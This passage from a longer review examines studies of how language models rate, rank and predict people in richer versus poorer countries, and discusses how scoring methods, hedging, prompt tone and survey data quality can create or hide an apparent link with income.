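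In a first test on topics with known answers, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with actual infant mortality and 0.82 with average temperature, so the model had learned a good deal about conditions in different places.

Manvi and colleagues then asked the models to rate places on their residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. By their definition, an unbiased model would rate every place the same, rate places at random or refuse. The models mostly rated places in Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East low, and places in North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia high. The table shows the rank correlations between these ratings and infant survival, which they use as a proxy for socioeconomic conditions.

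| Topic | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini Pro | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Attractiveness | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Morality | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Work ethic | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

For the two OpenAI models, the researchers also averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The highest correlation with infant survival on any of the five topics was 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's weighted ratings of intelligence. This was close to the 0.81 correlation between the same model's ratings of infant mortality and the actual rates.

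The prompt format probably isn't responsible, because the five models' ratings had little in common on topics mostly unrelated to geography, such as residents' average body temperature.

A rank correlation doesn't show how large the differences are, though. With weighted averages, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation for morality rose from 0.10 to 0.55, because the averages pick up differences far too small to change the rating a user would see. Manvi and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that takes size into account:

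bias score = rank correlation × average deviation × (answer rate)²

The average deviation is how far the ratings typically are from their mean, and the answer rate is the share of prompts the model answered. Gemini Pro scored 0.77 on morality. Dividing that by its correlation of 0.63 gives about 1.2, so its ratings of different places typically differed from the mean by at least 1.2 points, which a user could easily notice.

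Averaged over the five topics, the scores were 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.32 for Mixtral, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2. Scores for models of the same generation differed by a factor of six, so learning from the web doesn't inevitably produce a strong bias. But a low score can also come from refusals, because a model that answers half the prompts gets a quarter of the score it would get for answering them all.

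Infant survival is only an indirect measure of income. It predicted the ratings better than night-time light did, but night-time light reflects an area's total economic activity rather than income per person. Infant mortality is also especially high in much of Africa, so a model that rated every African place low, rich or poor, would produce a similar correlation. Comparing richer and poorer places within Africa would help show whether the low ratings are linked to poverty or to being in Africa.

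### Twenty million forced choices

In *The Silicon Gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. Each question named two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and they instructed the model to pick one. The questions covered 311 kinds of comparison, from safety and business climate to beauty, bread and smell. The places included 197 countries and territories, along with states, cities and neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States.

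The model compared every pair of countries in both orders, so each full comparison of the 197 countries took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times. If the two answers conflicted, neither country scored. On some questions the model always chose whichever country came first, and this scoring turns those answers into ties.

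When asked which country is "smarter", the model ranked every high-income country in the top group and most African countries in the lowest, with Chad last. Its rankings within countries looked similar. In Brazil, it ranked São Paulo and the Federal District well above the poorer northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it tended to pick neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents as having more beautiful people.

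Other rankings didn't follow wealth. India was in the top group for smartness. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", while Nigeria and Brazil ranked highly for music. Kerche and colleagues attribute these results to familiar associations, such as Persian poetry with Rumi and Costa Rica with its slogan "pura vida".

The University of Oxford (2026) summarised the study as showing that richer, well-documented regions repeatedly rank favourably. Kerche and colleagues inferred this pattern from their maps and didn't calculate how strongly any ranking correlates with income. They have published the full rankings, so the correlations would be easy to calculate.

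### What a forced choice can show

A forced choice shows which answer a model favours, but it can make a slight preference look overwhelming. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which raises the odds between two answers to the power of ten. A model that favours Denmark over Chad by 60 to 40 would then choose Denmark about 98 percent of the time. If Denmark had the same 60 to 40 advantage over every other country, it would score about 189 out of a possible 196.

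People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two countries in one word. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but every country it listed was rich and most were Western. At least some of the bias therefore remains in ordinary answers.

The rankings on the most offensive questions are also less complete. About 16 percent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common on topics such as ugliness, stupidity and laziness, and least common on safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid ranking societies.

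A model might also choose France over Chad simply because France appears in far more text. Asking the opposite question tests this, because a model that just picks the familiar name would choose it for both beauty and ugliness. Kerche and colleagues report that the pattern across neighbourhoods held when they asked where people were uglier, more ignorant or smellier, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the neighbourhood results.

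Another approach is to remove any factual reason for choosing one place over another. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 prompts that force a choice between regions in a context meant to be neutral. A consistent preference on these prompts would be harder to defend than a view about which country is safer.

### Predicting how satisfied people are with their lives

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues tested how accurately four models could predict people's satisfaction with life. The models were Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model was given descriptions of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, including their country, income, health, education and dozens of other details.

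On average, the models' predictions were off by between 1.57 points (GPT and Llama) and 1.80 points (Gemma) on a ten-point scale. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37 points, but the researchers had fitted it to 80 percent of the survey data, while the models saw no examples.

To test whether the errors vary with national income, Pataranutaporn and colleagues separated out the part of the error that people's personal characteristics predict and averaged it by country. For all four models, this average was higher in countries with lower GDP per head, lower internet use and lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

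That result doesn't necessarily mean that the models treat poor countries differently. They made larger errors about people at the extremes of income, health and perceived freedom. A poor country with more people at those extremes will have a higher average error even if the models are equally accurate about similar people in every country.

The other part is the error that remains for a country after accounting for those characteristics, which is better evidence about the country itself. For GPT, Gemma and Llama, this error rose sharply as GDP per head fell, but for Claude it was largely unrelated to GDP. These are correlations with one national measure at a time, so internet use or culture could explain them as well as income could. People's satisfaction may also be harder to predict in poorer countries, and larger regression errors there would suggest this.

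#### Too little difference between countries

The models' main mistake was predicting too little difference between countries. Among people with similar characteristics, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, and Llama's stayed within 0.2.

As a result, the models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where people report low satisfaction. They underestimated it in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia, where people are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest. A general bias against poor countries would have led to underestimates in both regions.

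All four models also predicted that satisfaction rises with personal income at nearly the same rate in less developed and more developed countries. In the survey, it rises more steeply in less developed countries.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues then told Claude in one sentence that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction than people in many other regions. Claude's predictions for the four African countries improved but remained too high, and its predictions for countries elsewhere shifted too.

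Models do better on some prediction tasks. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, covered 125 countries and found that models, especially Claude, could accurately predict how willing people think others are to contribute money to climate action. High overall accuracy could still hide larger errors in poor countries, but the result suggests that a model's knowledge of a country depends heavily on the topic.

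### Moral concerns in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Zewail and three co-authors (2026), tests how well models estimate people's moral values. The researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared 103,680 model answers with answers from 90,802 people.

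The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the total error across the six values was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers found the same pattern in a follow-up in nine non-English-speaking countries, where they surveyed 4,666 people and prompted the models in local languages. It also appeared in data from 63 countries on a different set of moral values.

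These regional differences don't show whether the errors vary with income. The Middle East includes some of the world's richest countries as well as much poorer ones, so its average is a poor guide to the effect of wealth. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, singled out press freedom as a national factor when he spoke to Dolan. The models may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. But press freedom tends to go with both income and liberal politics, so their effects are hard to separate, as with Qi and colleagues' result on internet freedom.

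Models could underestimate moral concern because they flatten differences between countries, not because they are prejudiced. If Nigerians tend to give higher ratings than Canadians on any survey and the models predict similar ratings for both, the predictions will be too low for Nigeria and too high for Canada. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the same flattening in life satisfaction. Distinguishing it from prejudice would require checking whether the models rank Canadians above Nigerians. The human sample also complicates the comparison because it was collected online and may overrepresent educated people with wider international contacts.

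### When a link with income is justified

Some links between income and ratings reflect real differences between countries. Infant mortality is generally higher in poorer countries, so a model that rates it higher there is correct. Treating that link as a bias would penalise accurate models.

Safety is a harder case because it depends partly on income but has many other causes. One test is to compare countries that have the same rates of murder, robbery and road deaths but very different incomes. If a model consistently picks the richer country as safer, it is relying on wealth, or something that goes with wealth, more than the facts support. Kerche and colleagues' safety rankings would allow this comparison for most of the world.

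Ratings of beauty and moral worth have no outcome to control for and no good reason to vary with income, so a strong income gradient in them is itself a bias. This makes Manvi and colleagues' correlations for attractiveness and morality more troubling than their slightly higher correlations for intelligence. When a model rates intelligence, it may be using schooling as a substitute, and schooling does differ with income. Kerche and colleagues call this kind of substitution proxy bias. It would explain the intelligence ratings but not justify them, because having less access to school doesn't make people less intelligent.

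Judging bias in predictions of life satisfaction requires comparing them with actual scores. The predicted scores for poorer countries could be lower than those for richer countries and still be too high, as they were for Ethiopia. A reader who saw only the predictions might infer a bias against poor countries when the error is in their favour.

### Income, region or reputation?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on income because they compared models' errors with GDP per head. For three of their four models, the results agree with Jian and colleagues' finding that most models imitate people in richer countries more accurately. The tendency to do worse on poorer countries extends beyond questions about values. WorldBench, a 2024 project cited by Kerche and colleagues, found models less accurate on basic facts about poorer countries, especially those in sub-Saharan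 Africa.

Unlike rankings of countries, the rankings within Brazil can't be explained by differences between national cultures. The model ranked São Paulo above Maranhão, which is poorer, though people in both states share a national government, a main language and much of a national culture. But the northern states also have larger Black, Indigenous and mixed-race populations and get less attention in the national media, so the result could reflect racial stereotypes or media coverage rather than wealth.

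A place's reputation in the text that models learn from would explain both the general pattern and the exceptions. Rich places get more coverage, and much of it is probably more flattering, so ratings would usually rise with income. A poorer country that is famous for something, as Iran is for poetry, would still be rated highly for it. Income would then be a useful predictor of a model's ratings only because it tends to go with a better reputation.

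## Could the scoring method itself produce a link with income?

The scoring method could produce at least part of the link with income. If people in poorer countries agree with each other more than people in richer countries do, a model that spreads its answers evenly over the options will match the poorer countries worse, even if it has no information about any country. Scoring such a model on the same countries would show how much of the link this effect explains, but the main results on income don't include that comparison.

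The lean towards secular, tolerant values is harder to dismiss because it persists when tone and wording change, and also appears when models have to choose between two actions instead of rating something on a scale. Four models from 2026 place countries on the value map too accurately to be guessing, and their largest errors include several rich countries.

### Americans, Iraqis and a coin toss

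Jian and colleagues interpret their example of trust in family as a pull towards the United States. GLM-4-9B estimated that about 40 percent of both Americans and Iraqis trust their family completely. This was about 20 points below the actual figure for Americans (about 60 percent) and at least 55 points below the figure for Iraqis (over 95 percent).

If the model were biased towards American answers, its figure for Iraqis should fall between 60 and 95 percent. Its actual figure of 40 percent is lower than either country's, so this bias can't be the whole explanation. A model that hedges by spreading probability across all the options would also give figures that are too low for both countries, and much too low for Iraqis.

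A 50/50 prediction shows how much hedging alone can affect the score. Suppose the question has only two answers, complete trust and anything less, and we score predictions as Jian and colleagues do, with one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Prediction for complete trust | Accuracy for Americans (60%) | Accuracy for Iraqis (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, 40% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.99 | 0.79 |

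The coin favours neither country, but it is 0.20 more accurate for Americans than for Iraqis, about four-fifths of the model's gap of 0.25.

The comparison across all the survey questions has the same problem. When the model answered as an Iraqi, its answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis on more than half of the questions, especially where the two countries differed most. But an even spread of answers is generally closer to whichever population is more divided. If Americans are more divided than Iraqis on most questions, answers chosen at random would also seem to lean towards the United States.

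Questions that divide Iraqis more than Americans could distinguish the two explanations. On those questions, a model biased towards the United States should still be closer to Americans, while a model that hedges should be closer to Iraqis.

Hedging can't explain every error. When Qwen2.5-72B answered in English as Jordanians, it put all the probability on freedom, the choice of most Americans, though most Jordanians choose security. The model scored 0.24 on that question, while an even split between the two answers would have scored 0.85.

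Jian and colleagues checked their method in two other ways. They described the imagined person in five formats, which changed accuracy by less than 1.3 percent, and found that the probabilities agreed well with the answers models wrote out. These checks show that the scores are stable, but a model that always hedged could pass both.

### Do people in poorer countries agree with each other more?

A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options scores a perfect 1 for an evenly divided population. For a unanimous population, it scores 0.69 if the question has two options, 0.45 if it has four and 0.24 if it has ten. A model that tends to spread its answers will therefore score higher for richer countries if their people disagree more, and the difference will be largest on questions with many options.

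The published examples fit this pattern.

| Question | United States | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in family | About 60% trust completely | Iraq: over 95% trust completely |
| Freedom or security | 70% choose freedom | Jordan: 90% choose security |
| Importance of God, from 1 to 10 | 39% choose 10 | China: 52% choose 1 |

In each case, the most popular answer is more popular in the poorer country. But researchers picked these examples because the countries differ sharply, so the examples can't show that poorer countries are more unanimous in general. People in rich countries can be fairly unanimous too, as Singaporeans were on Zhou and colleagues' question about interference by the police or military.

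The pattern is plausible for religion and sexual morality, where strict norms may leave little room for disagreement, but less so for questions about government. Some of the unanimity may also reflect respondents' habit of choosing strongly worded answers, a habit Muthukrishna and colleagues corrected for. Anyone with the survey's public data could check for a link with income by scoring an even spread of answers for every country and correlating the scores with income per head.

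### Why a Polish model did best on China

The way a country's answers are distributed can also make them easier to match. On the question about God, the Polish model Bielik imitated Chinese people better than it did Slovaks or Americans. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* calls this an artefact of distributional geometry. Over half of the Chinese respondents gave the same answer, so a model whose answers are bunched together can score well if they fall on that one. Americans are harder to match because many choose 10, a smaller group chooses 1, and the rest are spread in between.

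This is the reverse of the coin-toss problem. A model that spreads its answers out will match a unanimous country poorly, while one that concentrates its answers near the country's shared answer will match it well. The published averages and percentages are enough to calculate, or at least narrow down, how some very simple answering strategies would score on the same Wasserstein measure.

| Answerer | Distance from China | Distance from the United States |
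|---|---|---|
| Every number from 1 to 10 equally often | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| Always 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Always 7 | At least 0.47 | At least 0.29 |
| Bielik | 0.173 | 0.288 |

The first answerer seems to lean towards the United States and the second towards China, though neither uses any information about either country. Bielik's answers were further from Americans' answers than an even spread would be. The comparison is rough because Bielik's figures are averaged over groups defined by age, sex and education, which tends to raise them slightly.

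Geometry only partly explains Bielik's result. The model mostly answered 1 or 2 as Chinese people and between 5 and 8 as Slovaks and Americans, so it had learned that Chinese people are less religious. The scoring method gave more credit for this knowledge than for similar knowledge about Americans. The result also comes from only one question and three countries.

The same question shows how hedging can look like a cultural leaning. The middle of the scale is 5.5, while the average answer is 6.7 in the United States and 6.4 in Slovakia, so a middle answer about God counts as more secular than the average American or Slovak answer. A middle answer about homosexuality also looks permissive compared with answers from a country where most people say it is never justifiable. A model that hedged on every question might land on the same side of the value map as many rich countries.

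At least some models don't hedge on these questions. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini consistently rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, the highest possible score.

### Controls for the income studies

Scoring three artificial answerers would show how much of the link with income comes from the scoring method. The first gives every option the same probability. The second gives the world's average answers whichever country the prompt names, and the third always gives Americans' real answers.

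Researchers could score all three on the same questions and countries as the model, then subtract each one's score from the model's in each country. Suppose a model scores 0.70 for rich countries and 0.60 for poor ones, while an even spread of answers scores 0.72 and 0.64. The even spread would account for 0.08 of the model's 0.10 gap. Comparing the model with the American answerer would test Jian and colleagues' interpretation. If the model's scores vary across countries as that answerer's do, and not as the even spread's do, a pull towards the United States becomes much more likely.

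If a survey includes too many rich countries, its world average will lie closer to them, and even this control will show a link with income. Weighting countries by population would help, but India and China would then dominate the average.

Sukiennik and colleagues' score already includes a control of this kind, because it compares the models with the 20-country average. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* gives the figure needed for a similar control on the value map. On its map of 40 countries, which has a smaller scale than Tao and colleagues', the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. An answerer that always gave the world's average answers would therefore have an average error of about 0.40 units.

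| Answerer | Average distance from the country |
|---|---|
| World average | About 0.40 |
| Four models, no country named | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, country named | 0.238 |
| GPT-5.5, country named | 0.193 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, country named | 0.177 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, country named | 0.153 |

With no country named, the models did worse than the world average would, so their default answers weren't simply an average of everyone's. Naming the country made them do much better than the world average, so they had learned a good deal about how countries differ.

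The models also in most cases kept countries about as far apart as they really are. The clearest exception was Claude, which reduced the differences on the traditional to secular-rational axis by about a third. Flattening is therefore less likely to explain errors in these models than in the older ones that most income studies used. But the map uses only average answers, so a model could place a country correctly and still be wrong about how much its people disagree.

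### Accurate across countries, unreliable over time

The same study gives little sign that these newer models match richer countries better. Averaged over the four models, the error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors, though all three are rich and have plenty of text online. The study didn't test whether the error was related to income, and a few extreme cases could hide a trend among the other countries.

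The errors may have more to do with changes in a country's values than with its wealth. Values moved clearly in one direction or reversed course between about 1999 and 2023 in only 16 of the 40 countries, including all four of these East and Southeast Asian countries. Alternatively, models may infer a country's values partly from its wealth, which would make them overestimate self-expression in rich East Asian countries. The direction of the error for each country would help distinguish these explanations.

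The models' answers often matched a country as it was several years earlier. When the prompt named a country but no year, the survey closest to Claude's answers was on average 7.0 years older than the latest one. The average lag was 6.0 years for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. These estimates are rough because surveys are often five or more years apart. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference.

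The researchers also asked the models about earlier survey years and traced how each country moved across the map. For between 83 and 92 percent of countries, the models' direction of movement was within 90 degrees of the real change. Most countries became more secular and more self-expressive, so a model that moved every country that way would do well without any information about individual countries' histories.

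To control for this, the researchers shuffled the changes each model gave between periods. For example, they compared the change a model gave for 2005 to 2012 with the country's real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model's answers reflect when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. Shuffling clearly worsened the match for Gemini and only just did for Claude, but GPT-5.5 and Qwen matched about as well with the periods mixed up. The 14 countries with four surveys allow a better test. For those countries, GPT-5.5's answers also reflected timing to some extent, but Qwen's still did not.

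The models also understated change in the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, covering only 45 to 68 percent of the real distance, and overstated it in four stable countries. Six countries, including India, Indonesia and Japan, reversed direction. The four models produced a sharp turn of reasonable size in only four of the 24 combinations of model and country.

An outdated picture of countries' values could create a link between error and income if values change faster in poorer countries, or weaken one if they change faster in richer countries. Testing this would require comparing each country's error with both its income and how much its values had changed.

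### Changing the tone and wording

The prompt can also affect how closely a model seems to resemble rich countries. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of their instructions from neutral to friendly or combative, models moved on average towards the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. A combative tone raised them by 0.51 units on the vertical axis. Richer countries tend to be in that corner, so a study that used either tone might find a stronger resemblance to them than one that used neutral instructions.

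Nguyen and Ahmad also compared this kind of instability with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. If the ratio is above 1, a model's answer to a question varies so much that it can't be reliably distinguished from the average model's. This was the case for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, but GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on only two, so a larger model isn't necessarily more consistent. The question about abortion had the highest typical ratio.

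The ratio can't detect a lean that all the models share, because its formula compares models with each other and not with countries. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model's resemblance to rich countries is noise. Suppose every model rates homosexuality between 8 and 10 while people in some country rate it 1. The spread between models is small, so even modest noise could push the ratio above 1, but every model would still be at least seven points from that country.

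Adding the two kinds of noise also makes the test strict. If each is 0.6 times the spread between models, the ratio is 1.2. Combining them as independent sources of error would give √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85, so some of the 49 combinations would probably pass. But the test understates noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the researchers could not vary its random seed and counted its variation across repeats as zero.

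Small changes in wording also affected a question's reliability. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, to get around refusals by AceGPT-7B. That version was the least reliable of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the survey's wording lowered the median to 0.95.

Treating refusals as answers can be just as misleading. Purely as an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a missing answer on national pride from AceGPT-7B, a model tuned for Arabic, with a middling one. This placed the model near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

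These results are good reason to distrust a link with income that depends on a model's exact coordinates or on a single wording. They don't undermine the broader finding, since every model that could be placed on the map was on the self-expression side.

### Scenarios and free text

If hedging created the lean, the lean should weaken when models have no middle option. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* tested three small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba with two-option dilemmas about family, work and the law. One is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the two options, so a model with no preference would score 0.5.

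All three models already leaned towards the secular, self-expressive corner on ordinary survey questions, and the scenarios moved them further into it. On the survey questions, 40 percent of the answers from Alibaba's model had been 5 or 6 out of 10. These mid-scale answers had apparently made the lean look smaller than it was, rather than creating it.

The scenarios may not measure the same values as the survey. A devout member of a minority religion might welcome elective holidays, for example, but the test would count that choice as secular. The researchers compared scenario choices with ordinary survey answers from 65 Vietnamese people and found a significant link for six of the ten values. A Google model drafted the scenarios and may have made the secular options sound more reasonable. Two people and another model checked the 300 test scenarios for balance, realism and relevance, and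 passed all but four.

Scoring models on both axes may also partly count the same lean twice. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more secular or more self-expressive, its position on the other axis shifted too. People with more secular values also tend to have more self-expressive ones.

Free text could avoid the problem of fixed options, but there is little evidence from it. Benkler and colleagues (2023), cited in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found that models had a limited ability to represent non-Western moral outlooks. In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared four American and four Chinese models using fixed-choice questions and open-ended writing, and concluded that open-ended writing was the more promising test. They used a jury of language models to score the writing at scale. The scoring models might share the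 leanings of the models they scored, and comparing models from two countries can't show whether free text produces a link with income.

### Averages, old surveys and neighbouring countries

The survey data are also imperfect, because national averages hide differences between richer and poorer people in the same country. In the World Values Survey data that Jian and colleagues used, answers differed most between countries, with an average divergence of 0.478, but the average divergence between income groups was 0.281, more than half as large.

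These differences could produce a link with national income even if models treated every country alike. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.75 for better-off people and 0.60 for poorer people in every country. A country where 80 percent of people are better off would score 0.72, and one where 20 percent are would score 0.63. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models imitated people from higher social classes more accurately. Comparing people with similar living standards in different countries would test this, but the survey's income steps are relative to each country, so the eighth step in Ethiopia doesn't mean the same living standard as in the United States.

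The quality of the survey data may also vary with income. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* reports that missing answers are concentrated on moral and political questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The paper uses 13 components to place a country on its map, but Iraq has data for only 8 of them, and Egypt and China for 10. Some of the apparent mismatch between those countries and a model could therefore come from errors in the survey data.

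Surveys within a single wave can also be years apart. In the latest wave, Argentina was surveyed in 2017 and India in 2023, so a model from 2026 is compared with figures that are nine years old for Argentina and three years old for India.

Finally, countries aren't independent pieces of evidence. Neighbours often share a religion, a language and a history, and they tend to have similar incomes. Suppose 60 countries fall into 12 regions of five, and that 70 percent of the variation in both income and model accuracy is between regions. A standard correction gives:

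1 + (5 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.96

The 60 countries would then carry about as much information as 20 unrelated ones, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.44, instead of about 0.25, to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Atari and colleagues allowed for resemblance between neighbours when they tested cultural distance. Jian and colleagues corrected for testing many correlations at once but treated countries as independent, so the weaker links they found with GDP per head may be less reliable than they look.
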